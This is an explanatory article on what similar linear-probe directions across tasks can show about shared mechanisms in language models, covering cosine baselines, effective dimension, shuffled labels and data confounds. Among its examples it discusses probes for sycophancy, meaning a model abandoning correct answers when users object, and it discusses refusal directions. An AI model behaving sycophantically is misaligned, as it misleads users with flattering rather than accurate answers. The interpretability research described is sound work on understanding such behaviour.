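# What Similar Probe Directions Across Tasks Can and Cannot Show About Shared Mechanisms

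## What is a probe direction, and why does similarity seem to show a shared mechanism?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the internal states of a neural network. For example, a probe might use a language model's state partway through a sentence to predict whether the sentence is true, or whether the model will refuse a request. Training a probe yields a direction in the space of internal states. The further a state lies along that direction, the more likely the probe considers one label over the other. Researchers who train probes on two different tasks sometimes find that the two directions are nearly parallel, and many of them conclude that the model uses the same mechanism for both tasks. Whether that follows depends on what a direction is and what else could make two directions parallel.

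### Activations and the residual stream

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, for each token position. Any vector that the model computes between input and output is an activation. The most important one is the residual stream, the running vector at each position to which every layer adds its output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and at any depth it is simply a sum:

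stream = starting vector for the token + outputs of all earlier layers

Two kinds of component supply those outputs. Attention heads take information from the stream at one token and add it to the stream at another. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers pass each position's vector separately through a bank of artificial neurons. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, while a single head often works with only 64 or 128, so different components can keep their information separate.

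A writer of a direction is a component that adds to the stream along that direction. A reader is a later component whose output depends on that direction.

### Three ways to compute a direction

All the usual methods for finding a probe direction start with two sets of inputs, such as true and false statements, and record an activation h for each input at the same layer, often at the last token.

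The simplest method takes the mean activation of each class and subtracts one from the other. This is the difference-of-means direction:

d = μ₁ − μ₀

Logistic regression instead learns a weight vector w and an offset b from the labelled examples. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, use the standard form:

p(label = 1) = σ(w·h + b)

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until the predicted probabilities fit the labels. The vector w is perpendicular to the boundary between the classes. The probe direction is w scaled to length one. It does not include the offset b, which only sets the boundary's position.

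The Fisher direction, from linear discriminant analysis, corrects the difference of means for the spread of the data:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Σ is the within-class covariance, which measures how much activations within a class vary along each axis and how the axes vary together. Suppose the class means differ by (1, 1), but the second axis has four times the variance of the first. The Fisher direction is then (1, 0.25), which gives more weight to the less noisy axis. For two Gaussian classes with equal covariance, this direction separates the classes best, and logistic regression converges to it as the amount of data grows. If the axes are uncorrelated and have equal variance within each class, all three methods give the same direction.

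On real activations, the methods often find similar directions, but not always. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared difference-of-means and logistic-regression directions for traits such as honesty and compassion. The average cosine similarity was between 0.94 and 0.99 in three cases and 0.80 in a fourth. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tried all three methods and chose logistic regression because it carried over best between domains.

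Cosine similarity, the usual measure of how nearly parallel two vectors are, divides their dot product by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), the dot product is 12 + 12 = 24 and each length is 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. If v is instead (4, −3), the cosine is 0 and the vectors are at right angles. Intermediate values are easy to overrate. At a cosine of 0.75, the vectors are about 41 degrees apart, and 44% of one vector's squared length comes from its component perpendicular to the other.

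### Circuits and interventions

A probe only reads a model's activations, so to find out what causes a behaviour, researchers change something inside the model and watch the output. They look for a circuit, a set of components and connections that together cause the behaviour. *Artificial Unintelligence?* (2026), for example, looks for the neurons a model uses to work out what day falls twelve days after Wednesday.

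The three recurring interventions are ablation, activation patching and steering. Ablation removes a component's output, or the part of an activation along one direction. *CircuitKIT* (2026) explains that researchers replace what they remove with zero, a mean or a resampled value, and that this choice can change the conclusion. *MURANO* (2026) describes activation patching as taking an activation from a run on one input, inserting it at the matching place in a run on another, and measuring the change in the output. Steering adds a multiple of a direction v to the activations h while the model generates: h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength.

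Two tasks share a mechanism if the same causally active components pass the same information in the same way in both.

### How researchers draw the inference

Nearly parallel probe directions seem to show a shared mechanism for two reasons. First, two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) gives the standard deviation of their cosine as 1/√d, or 0.016 to 0.020 for residual streams of 2,560 to 4,096 dimensions, so a cosine of 0.75 is about 40 standard deviations from zero. Second, a component that reads one of two nearly parallel directions will also respond to the other.

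Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, infer a shared mechanism from similar directions more carefully than most. They asked whether models use the same process to decline questions they lack the knowledge to answer and to decline harmful requests. They built 213 sets of four prompts, each containing one prompt for each kind of refusal and a closely matched answerable control for each of those two prompts. For each kind of refusal, they subtracted the control activations from the refusal activations and averaged the results to get a difference-of-means direction. The cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 in all six models at the layer where the two directions were most similar. They conclude that "a shared initial mechanism commits to refusing" before later layers supply the grounds for the refusal.

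They also report that each direction has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 onto the line midway between the two, and take this to mean that the shared part dominates. For two unit vectors with cosine c, this projection is always √((1 + c)/2), so it adds no information beyond the cosine. The formula gives 0.92 to 0.95 for the cosines they found, and would give 0.71 for two perpendicular directions. Their interventions are stronger evidence. Adding either direction to the stream generally made the models refuse harmless prompts more often, strongly in one model family and weakly in another. They also ablated attention heads, but chose heads that contribute to the part of the direction specific to knowledge refusals, so the ablation doesn't show which components produce the shared part.

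Other papers also treat low similarity as evidence that mechanisms are distinct. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) compares steering vectors for a model's decisions to search, to run code and to ask the user a question. High overlap would indicate that the decisions "recruit similar regions of the model's feature space", and low overlap that they are largely distinct. The cosines were between 0.32 and 0.64, and the paper concludes that the three vectors have little in common. The field has no agreed threshold, however, and *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) treats a cosine of 0.47 as a sign of alignment.

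Some papers claim only a shared direction. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) infers one for machine-written text from similar probe vectors across 16 datasets, and makes no claim about the components behind it.

### Five claims inside one inference

"The directions are similar, so the mechanism is shared" bundles together five claims of rising strength:

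1. The two directions are more similar than chance would make them.
2. The similarity comes from the concept, and not from the materials used to measure it.
3. A probe for one task works on the other, which researchers call transfer.
4. The model uses the direction in both tasks, so that changing an activation along it changes what the model does.
5. The same components write the direction and read it in both tasks.

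A cosine bears directly on the first claim alone. Each further claim needs evidence of its own.

Probe directions can be more similar than chance because the materials used to find them overlap. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) tested six concepts unrelated to morality, whose probe directions had cosines near zero. When all six were instead contrasted with the same 40 neutral statements, the mean cosine rose to 0.53, about double the 0.26 between the moral concepts the paper studied. The shared neutral statements had created a common direction, roughly "any loaded content against bland text". Similarly, *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) attributes about a third of the apparent similarity between emotion directions in a speech model to the recordings having speakers in common.

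Suppose that the concept does account for the similarity. A probe may still fail to transfer, because its accuracy depends on the offset b and on how the new data varies along the part of the direction that the tasks do not share. The two kinds of refusal are a case in point. Son and colleagues found that probes trained on safety refusals classified knowledge refusals with 80 to 86% accuracy, while probes trained on knowledge refusals managed only 58 to 63% on safety refusals, where guessing gives 50%. Cosine similarity is the same in both orders, so it cannot predict such an asymmetry. (The cosines came from difference-of-means directions and the accuracies from separately trained probes, whose weights may have been less alike.)

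Transfer also doesn't show that the model uses the direction. A probe needs only a pattern that correlates with the label, and the same pattern can do so in two tasks without affecting the output in either. *Position* (2026), a critique of research on misaligned behaviour, warns that probes may recover statistical regularities in activations "rather than features used in computation". Ying and colleagues found something similar for truth. Steering along a direction that separated true from false across many domains slightly worsened the model's answers, while steering along directions specific to one domain improved them.

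The last gap, between using the same direction and using the same components, follows from the arithmetic of the residual stream. The stream is a sum, so its extent along a direction d is a sum too:

stream·d = (starting vector)·d + (output of component 1)·d + (output of component 2)·d + …

If heads A and B contribute 3 and 2 in one task, and head C contributes 5 in the other, a probe gives 5 both times. It measures only the total, so it can't show which heads contributed or how much each one added. It provides even less information about the components that read the stream, because they act after the point where the probe measures it.

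A case from a real model suggests that this can happen in practice. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) studied how GPT-2 Small, an early language model, completes sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. The signals of one attention head in the circuit for one ordering of the names closely matched those of a different head, one layer later, in the circuit for the other ordering. These signals are not probe directions, but they show that different components can carry similar information. Determining whether tasks share a mechanism requires experiments on the components themselves, such as the head-by-head patching in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026).

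### Why low similarity does not refute a shared mechanism

Researchers also treat low similarity as evidence of different mechanisms. Genadi and colleagues studied sycophancy, here a model's tendency to abandon a correct answer when the user objects. They compared their probe weights with those of a known "truthful" direction, head by head, and found a mean cosine of −0.22. They infer "related but distinct mechanisms" from this limited overlap. Their steering results are better evidence, because steering along the truthful direction improved accuracy without reducing the model's reversals, while steering along the sycophancy direction did reduce them. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) likewise takes low cosines between probes as evidence that models have no universal representation of truth.

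Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, objects that sharing components and sharing directions are "logically independent". This is because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, which tokens an attention head takes information from is separate from what information it moves. A head could pick out the same tokens in two tasks but carry different content from them, and so write in perpendicular directions. In a partial example from Pandey, the heads most active when a model agrees with an opinion overlap far more than chance with those most active in sycophancy about facts, yet the cosine between the opinion and factual directions is below 0.14 in absolute value. Disabling the heads had only small and inconsistent effects on opinions, so the example shows shared components but does not establish a shared mechanism in the full sense.

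Cleaner evidence comes from small transformers trained on artificial sequences, where researchers know in advance what the model must compute. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* reports that the same attention heads can perform several independent computations, with results in perpendicular subspaces of the residual stream.

A low cosine can also mean that one of the two directions is a poor estimate. In Emu3.5, a model that generates both text and images, Zeng and colleagues found cosines close to zero between text-derived and image-derived vectors for seven of eight concepts. The text vectors still steered images slightly better, on average, than the image vectors. The image vectors steered even images only weakly, so the low cosines may result more from how the researchers extracted the vectors than from how the model represents the concepts.

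## How much similarity arises by chance?

Similar directions are evidence of something shared only if unrelated directions would be less similar. The usual baseline for unrelated directions is a cosine similarity with a standard deviation of 1/√d, which assumes that the directions are spread evenly over all d dimensions. Directions computed from real activations are spread unevenly, and their cosines can be ten times as large by chance.

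### Random directions in an evenly spread space

Take a fixed unit vector u and a random unit vector v that is equally likely to point anywhere in d dimensions. Rotating the axes so that u becomes the first axis changes no angles, and the cosine between the two vectors is then v₁, the first coordinate of v. The squared coordinates of v sum to 1 and all d coordinates behave alike, so each squared coordinate averages 1/d. Positive and negative values of v₁ are equally likely. The cosine therefore has:

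mean = 0, standard deviation = 1/√d

*Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) applies this argument to a space of 384 dimensions and gets a standard deviation of 0.051 for the cosine, or about 2.9 degrees either side of a right angle. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the exact distribution. In d dimensions, the density of a cosine z is proportional to (1 − z²)^((d−3)/2). This is very close to a normal curve when d is large, and at d = 4096, cosines beyond ±0.05 almost never occur.

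Even a small cosine can exceed such a narrow baseline. Zeng and colleagues count a cosine as above chance if it exceeds two standard deviations. In Emu3.5, their text-derived and image-derived vectors for age have a cosine of 0.07, which is five standard deviations above zero even though the vectors are 86 degrees apart.

### Random directions when variance is uneven

Now let x and y be independent random vectors with mean zero and covariance Σ, so that they vary more along some axes than others. For a fixed x, the average of (x·y)² over all y is xᵀΣx. Averaging that over x gives tr(Σ²), where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The average squared length of each vector is tr(Σ). Dividing the first average by the product of the two squared lengths gives:

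average of cos² ≈ tr(Σ²) / (tr Σ)²

The result is approximate because it replaces the average of a ratio with a ratio of averages. It works well when the random vectors have similar lengths, and less well when one or two axes account for most of the variance.

The reciprocal of this quantity is the effective dimension D. If s₁, s₂, … are the variances along the principal axes of the data, then:

D = (tr Σ)² / tr(Σ²) = (s₁ + s₂ + …)² / (s₁² + s₂² + …)

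Many papers call D the participation ratio, which *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) traces back to 1970. It equals d when all axes have the same variance, and 1 when a single axis has all the variance. The standard deviation of the cosine is now about 1/√D instead of 1/√d.

Suppose two probe directions in a 4,096-dimensional stream have a cosine of 0.3. If random directions are spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two of them has a standard deviation of 0.016, so 0.3 is about 19 standard deviations from zero. If the effective dimension is 50, the standard deviation is 0.14, so 0.3 is only about 2 standard deviations from zero, and roughly one random pair in thirty would have a cosine at least that far from zero.

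A few strong axes are enough to cause this. If ten of the 4,096 axes each have 1,000 times the variance of each of the remaining axes, those ten hold 71% of the total variance and D falls to about 20.

### A shared mean is different from uneven variance

Researchers use the word anisotropy for two separate properties of activations, and only one of them affects a difference-of-means direction.

The first is a common mean. Write each activation as m + e, where m is the mean over all inputs and e is the deviation of one input from it. Two unrelated activations then have an average cosine of about:

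‖m‖² / (‖m‖² + tr Σ)

If the squared length of the mean is three times the total variance, unrelated activations have a cosine of about 0.75. Zeng and colleagues measured this value for random text tokens in the middle layers of UniAR, another model that generates both text and images. The cosine fell to 0.17 after they rescaled the activations to unit length and subtracted the midpoint between the text and image means.

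A difference of means does not contain the shared component m, because (m + e₁) − (m + e₀) = e₁ − e₀. Zeng and colleagues point this out for their own steering vectors. m also doesn't affect the direction found by logistic regression with an unpenalised offset b, because b absorbs any constant shift of the activations. It does affect a probe trained without an offset on uncentred activations.

The second property is unequal variance, which lowers D. Subtracting a constant from the activations does not change their variances. Either property can occur without the other. If half of the activations lie near +10 on one axis and half near −10, the average cosine between random pairs is about zero, yet D is about 1. For a round cloud of points far from the origin, the average cosine is near 1 and D equals d.

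For this reason, the average cosine between random activations cannot provide the baseline for probe directions. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) reports this average alongside IsoScore, a measure of how evenly the variance spreads across dimensions, and treats the two as measures of different properties. Researchers need to subtract the mean before computing D. Otherwise the mean counts as one very large axis, and D reflects the shared direction instead of the spread around it.

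### How researchers found the two kinds of anisotropy

In 2018, Mu and Viswanath proposed subtracting the common mean. A year later, Ethayarajh measured how narrow a cone language model activations occupy, and later work has largely kept that approach. For example, *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) computes the average cosine over 10,000 random pairs of code samples at each layer. It also computes the ratio of the mean activation's length to the average activation length. When all activations have the same length, the average cosine is the square of this ratio.

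The common mean is still large in recent models. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found average cosines above 0.90 between unrelated questions in several Qwen models. The mean can also distort comparisons between models. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) compared how different model families arrange their vocabularies. Removing each vocabulary's mean vector raised agreement between families from 0.498 to 0.885.

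According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), Timkey and van Schijndel first reported in 2021 that certain dimensions of GPT-2 take extremely large values. In 2024 Sun and colleagues described massive activations, which are single coordinates with an absolute value above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median for the same token.

Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, applied that definition to 24 open models on the same 5,000 texts and found massive activations in 20 of them. The largest value, about 700,000, came from Gemma 3 27B, while the Qwen3.5 models peaked in the hundreds. Model size alone did not explain the differences.

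The effect of massive activations on a comparison of directions depends on which tokens the data contain. These activations usually occur at the first token of a text and at a few delimiters. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) proved that a massive activation at one token makes one direction dominate the text's activations. If M is the squared length of the first token's activation and R is the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, the strongest direction accounts for at least M/(M + R) of the total squared length. If the first token's activation is 1,000 times as long as each of 1,000 others, this lower bound is 99.9%.

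They also tested the cause by removing what the first MLP layer adds to the first token in Llama 3 8B. The massive activation did not form, and the activations no longer collapsed towards one direction.

A probe that reads only the last token of each prompt usually leaves out the first token. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* reports that massive activations, where they do occur in the probe's data, are much the same across inputs. If every example contains the same large value, that value is part of the mean and cancels. The problem arises when a dataset mixes tokens with and without massive activations, because the difference between them becomes variance.

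### Effective dimension in real models

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, counted the principal axes needed to cover a given share of the variance in activations. They used activations at the positions of English words in short sentences. The counts for middle layers set an upper limit on D, shown in the last column.

| Model | Dimensions | Axes for 50% of variance | Axes for 90% of variance | D is at most about |
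|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 8 | 794 | 32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 240 | 2,051 | 900 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4,096 | 310 | 2,279 | 1,150 |

Li and Subramani link the collapse in the first three models to outlier dimensions. Values in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B reach about 8,000, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B. Some of the words come first in their sentences, so first-token activations may account for part of the collapse. If so, a dataset without first tokens would have a much higher effective dimension in the same models.

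Data on a narrow subject have a low effective dimension even without such outliers. In *When and How Long?*, Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026) averaged the activations of Gemma 2 2B for each of the 365 days of the year and found an effective dimension of 11.5 in a space of 2,304. They calculate that this makes the standard deviation of a cosine 14 times (√(2304/11.5)) the value given by the usual formula. The standard deviation is then 0.29, so two unrelated difference-of-means directions from these data would often have a cosine of 0.3.

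Chance similarity is not necessarily lower in wider models. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, studied 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. Guda removed the part of each activation along the direction of the token the model was about to predict, then examined the axes along which prompts differed most. For prompts that call for a one-token answer, these axes had an effective dimension below ten in every model, regardless of its width. More varied prompts spread the activations over more axes, but in the truth data of Ying and colleagues the effective dimension was still below 100 out of 8,192.

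Chance similarity also depends on the layer. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026), which studied how models represent short and long time horizons, found that the participation ratio followed a U-shape across layers, so chance similarity is greatest around the middle of the network. Researchers therefore need to compute D at the same layer as their probes, from the same activations they used to train them.

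The choice of effective dimension matters even for high cosines, such as the 0.70 to 0.79 that Son and colleagues report between two refusal directions. Those values are about five standard deviations from zero if the effective dimension is 50, but only about two and a half if it is 11.5.

### The shuffled-label baseline

Instead of assuming a distribution for random directions, researchers can generate random directions from their own data. The procedure keeps the activations and the training method, and destroys only the link between activations and labels:

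1. Record the activations for tasks A and B as in the real experiment.
2. Within each task, reassign the labels at random, keeping the number of examples in each class.
3. Train a probe on each task's shuffled labels, with the same method and settings as the real probes.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between the two shuffled directions.
5. Repeat many times, and count how often a shuffled cosine is at least as far from zero as the real one.

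If c of N shuffles produce a similarity at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (c + 1)/(N + 1). With 100 shuffles, the p-value cannot fall below 0.0099, however strong the real similarity is.

The second step needs care when examples are not independent. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) used shuffled labels to check the accuracy of probes on models of brain recordings. Because recordings from one person resemble each other, the study shuffled labels by participant rather than by recording. A probe that separated two types of dementia scored 0.670, where 0.5 is guessing. This was not clearly better than chance, since the scores of the shuffled probes had a standard deviation of 0.106 and the p-value was 0.099. The equivalent for language models would be to keep all prompts with the same template or topic together when shuffling.

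Many steering vectors come from matched pairs of prompts, such as a true and a false version of one sentence. Shuffling then means flipping a coin for each pair to decide which member counts as positive. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, did this for a vector against sycophancy in Qwen3-14B, built from 128 pairs. They generated 320 random directions by each of three methods and measured each direction's cosine similarity with the real vector.

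| Source of random directions | Standard deviation of the cosine |
|---|---|
| Evenly spread over the whole space | 0.014 |
| Random within the top eight principal axes | 0.34 |
| Random signs for the real pairs | 0.58 |

The middle figure is close to 1/√8, or 0.35, the value for two random directions in eight dimensions. A figure this close requires about nine tenths of the real vector's squared length to lie within those eight axes.

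The last figure is larger still because the real direction is part of what the shuffle recombines. Each pair has a difference vector, and the real steering vector is the average of all of them. If the individual differences lie largely along that average, then adding them with random signs produces another vector near the same line, pointing one way or the other. Luo and colleagues show that the standard deviation is approximately:

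A = (typical size of a difference along the real direction) / (typical length of a difference)

Here "typical" means the root mean square. For this vector, A was 0.61, close to the measured 0.58. The number of pairs cancels out of the formula, so collecting more pairs does not narrow the baseline. A quarter of the shuffled directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the real vector.

These figures compare shuffled directions with the real one from the same pairs, so they are not a baseline for two tasks. For that, researchers would shuffle each task separately and compare the results with each other. If S_A and S_B are the covariances of the two sets of shuffled directions, the average squared cosine is about:

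tr(S_A S_B) / (tr S_A · tr S_B)

If the classes in both tasks differ strongly along the same direction, that difference adds to the variance of both datasets and widens the shuffled baseline. A real cosine inside the shuffled range therefore doesn't prove that the similarity is accidental. Measuring the covariance within each class, after subtracting the class means, removes this effect.

### Why the baseline depends on the type of probe

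With shuffled labels, a difference of means is the difference between the averages of two random groups. If the groups have n₁ and n₀ examples, its covariance is approximately:

(1/n₁ + 1/n₀) Σ

Here Σ is the covariance of all the activations together, so the directions vary most where the activations vary most, and their baseline is 1/√D. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves a related result for a fixed group and a random sample of N examples from the other group. The total variance of the difference is tr(Σ)/N, so larger samples make the random part of the vector shorter but don't change how it spreads over the axes. The cosine doesn't depend on length, so the shuffled baseline stays the same however many examples there are.

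A shuffled Fisher direction behaves in the opposite way. It multiplies the same random difference by Σ⁻¹, which turns a covariance proportional to Σ into one proportional to:

Σ⁻¹ Σ Σ⁻¹ = Σ⁻¹

Shuffled Fisher directions therefore vary most along the axes where the activations vary least. The next table applies the formula for the average squared cosine to three artificial datasets with 4,096 dimensions.

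| Variance along the axes | Baseline for difference of means | Baseline for Fisher direction |
|---|---|---|
| Equal on all axes | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 1,000 on ten axes, 1 on the rest | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| 0.001 on ten axes, 1 on the rest | 0.016 | 0.22 |

So on the same data, a cosine of 0.2 could easily arise by chance for one type of probe but be very unlikely to for another. Random directions drawn with covariance Σ are a suitable baseline only for difference-of-means probes.

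In practice, researchers rarely use the exact inverse. When there are fewer examples than dimensions, some axes have no measured variance, so Σ has no inverse. Fadnavis and colleagues had 365 vectors in 2,304 dimensions, so they added a small constant to every variance before inverting the matrix to rescale their data. This is a form of regularisation, which keeps a solution stable by penalising large weights.

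Ridge regression, the type of probe that Li and Subramani used, has this built in. Its weights are:

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

The rows of X are the activations, Y contains the labels, I is the identity matrix and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For n examples with the mean subtracted, XᵀX is n times the covariance. If the labels are shuffled, the variance of the probe direction along an axis with variance s is proportional to:

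s / (s + λ/n)²

When λ/n is much larger than every s, this is proportional to s, and the probe behaves like a difference of means. When λ/n is much smaller than every s, it is proportional to 1/s, as for the Fisher direction. In between, the axes with variance close to λ/n contribute most. Training on more examples with the same λ therefore moves the probe towards the Fisher direction and changes its baseline. Logistic regression with a penalty on its weights changes in a similar way. For both kinds of probe, the shuffled probes need the same penalty and number of examples as the real ones.

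### Baselines for subspaces

Some concepts need several directions, as a date can need two coordinates, like a position on a circle. For these concepts, researchers compare two k-dimensional subspaces by their principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest such angle between directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on up to the kth.

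The squared cosines of these angles have a simple sum. Choose k perpendicular unit vectors in each subspace, take the dot product of every vector in one with every vector in the other, and add up the squares. There are k² such products. For random subspaces in an evenly spread space each square averages 1/d, so:

average of (cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θₖ) = k²/d

Each squared cosine therefore averages k/d. Fadnavis and colleagues checked this with 10,000 random subspaces, which served as the baseline for an experiment on whether a model uses the directions a probe finds. For k = 4 and d = 2,304, the four squared cosines should sum to 0.0069 on average. The simulated average was the same, with a standard deviation of 0.0025.

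Uneven variance also raises this baseline. If each subspace is spanned by k random vectors with covariance Σ, and k is much smaller than the effective dimension D, the sum is roughly k²/D. For k = 4, the sum is about 0.32 when D is 50, and about 0.004 when variance is spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions.

Researchers use simulation to estimate chance overlap for more complicated measures. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compares the weight matrices of attention heads. Pairs of random matrices had an average overlap of 0.14 rather than zero, because each head covers a sizeable share of the dimensions. The paper found no formula for chance overlap under a version of the measure that gives more weight to the directions in which the stream varies. Instead, it multiplied 1,000 pairs of random matrices by the directions and spread of the real data and averaged their overlaps.

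The choice of what to randomise can decide the conclusion. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* compared six-dimensional subspaces from different model families, computed from a displacement vector for each word. The overlap was 0.698. Shuffling the words gave a baseline of 0.025, which made the shared structure look large, but it also destroyed the pattern of which words had larger displacements. When the paper kept the size of each word's displacement and randomised only its direction, the baseline rose to 0.636. That left only 0.063 of the overlap, about 9%, attributable to the directions.

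## How can the choice of data make two directions similar?

The cosine similarity between two probe directions can be far above every chance baseline because of the examples rather than the model. If two experiments use the same neutral sentences, speakers or prompt template, both directions will contain whatever those materials contribute, and collecting more data of the same kind will not remove it.

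### Shared neutral examples

Researchers often measure a concept by contrasting texts that contain it with neutral texts. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) calls this a unipolar comparison, whereas a bipolar comparison contrasts two opposites, such as positive and negative sentiment. Researchers making unipolar comparisons may be tempted to reuse one neutral set for every concept.

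Let a and b be the mean activations for two concepts, and n the mean for the neutral texts. Suppose the three vectors are perpendicular to one another and all have length L. Then:

(a − n)·(b − n) = a·b − a·n − n·b + n·n = L²

‖a − n‖² = ‖b − n‖² = 2L²

cos(a − n, b − n) = L² / 2L² = 1/2

A drawing gives the same result. Three points at equal distances from one another form an equilateral triangle, so the two sides that meet at n are 60 degrees apart. The cosine grows as the neutral texts become less like either concept. It is 0.8 if n is twice as long as a and b, and 0.2 if n is half as long.

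Such high cosines occur in practice. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (Gangloff, 2026) computed difference-of-means directions for 136 mathematical concepts, such as rings and metric spaces. In one 7-billion-parameter model, the mean cosine between concepts was 0.80 when the contrast texts were about subjects like cooking and law, and still 0.73 when they were general mathematical texts. Texts about one structure scored almost as high on an unrelated structure as on a broader structure that includes it.

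To correct this, Gangloff subtracted the average over all the concepts instead. This brought the mean cosine to 0.00 and made related structures easier to tell from unrelated ones. The near-zero mean, however, is a result of the subtraction itself. Vectors measured from their own average add up to zero, so k such vectors of equal length have an average pairwise cosine of exactly −1/(k − 1). That is negligible for 136 concepts, but for two tasks it is −1 regardless of the model. Centring therefore works for ranking similarities within a large set of concepts, but not for comparing a single pair of tasks.

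Each task's neutral texts need to match its positive texts in everything except the concept. Giving each task its own neutral texts is not enough, because if both neutral sets are equally bland, their means will be nearly the same and the cosine will stay near 1/2.

### Matched control concepts

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* used such a design to study the six categories of Moral Foundations Theory, from psychology: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each category had 40 moral sentences, each paired with a neutral sentence of similar length, structure and topic. The study got its mean cosine of 0.26 from probes trained on 32 of these pairs per category in OLMo-2 1B, a small open model.

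The six unrelated control concepts were sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. With neutral twins, their probe directions had a mean cosine of 0.013. All six probes reached 100% accuracy at their best layer, so the low cosine was not due to probes failing to find their concepts. With a shared neutral pool, the mean cosine for the same concepts was 0.53, close to the 1/2 that the algebra gives for unrelated concepts.

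The controls make it unlikely that the method alone produced the 0.26, but they don't rule out some other property the moral sentences share. Moral statements tend to be emotionally charged, and the study does not establish whether the shared part of the directions is moral or emotional. Sentiment was one of the controls, but the other five control concepts were unemotional, so the controls couldn't show whether emotional concepts have similar directions. The study proposes but does not include a further control: emotional, non-moral sentences, each paired with a neutral version.

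The control concepts, such as tense and topic, are also less alike than the moral ones, so there is less reason to expect them to share a direction. Six subdivisions of one ordinary subject, such as six sports, would be a closer match for six subdivisions of morality.

The mean cosine also depends on the type of probe. At the first layer, it was 0.22 for moral directions from trained probes and 0.41 for those computed as differences of means. So control concepts and shuffled baselines both need the same type of probe as the real result.

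### Correlated labels on the same examples

Sometimes researchers use the same examples for both tasks. Suppose they label a set of sentences for truth and for politeness, and the true sentences happen to be polite more often than the false ones. The two probe directions will then be similar even if the activations contain no information about either property.

To see why, code the labels yᵢ and zᵢ as +1 or −1, with equal numbers of each, and let the activations hᵢ be independent noise with mean zero and covariance Σ. The two differences of means are:

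d_A = (2/N)(y₁h₁ + … + y_N h_N)

d_B = (2/N)(z₁h₁ + … + z_N h_N)

In the dot product d_A·d_B, terms that combine two different sentences average to zero. A term that combines a sentence with itself averages yᵢzᵢ tr(Σ). This gives:

average of d_A·d_B = (4/N) · r · tr(Σ)

average of ‖d_A‖² = average of ‖d_B‖² = (4/N) · tr(Σ)

Here r is the average of yᵢzᵢ, which is the correlation between the two sets of labels. The cosine is therefore about r. If the labels agree on 160 of 200 sentences, r is 0.6, so two directions fitted to pure noise have an expected cosine of about 0.6. N cancels out, so 20,000 sentences with the same rate of agreement would give the same result.

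A shuffled-label baseline has to preserve the correlation between the two tasks' labels. Shuffling each task's labels separately destroys this correlation and produces cosines around zero, which makes a cosine of 0.6 look like strong evidence of a shared mechanism. The correct procedure shuffles each sentence's two labels as a pair, and the shuffled cosines then centre on 0.6.

Real signals make the problem worse. Suppose the model represents truth and politeness along perpendicular directions a and b of equal length. True sentences are polite more often, so the difference between true and false sentences also contains some of b:

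d_A = a + r·b

d_B = b + r·a

cos(d_A, d_B) = 2r / (1 + r²)

For r = 0.6 the cosine is 0.88, although the model represents the two properties entirely separately. Paired shuffling would not detect this, because 0.88 is well above the shuffled average of 0.6. Using different sentences for each task would not help either if truth and politeness correlate in both sets. A Fisher direction is less affected, because politeness also varies among the true sentences and among the false ones, and the inverse covariance reduces the weight on directions that vary within a class.

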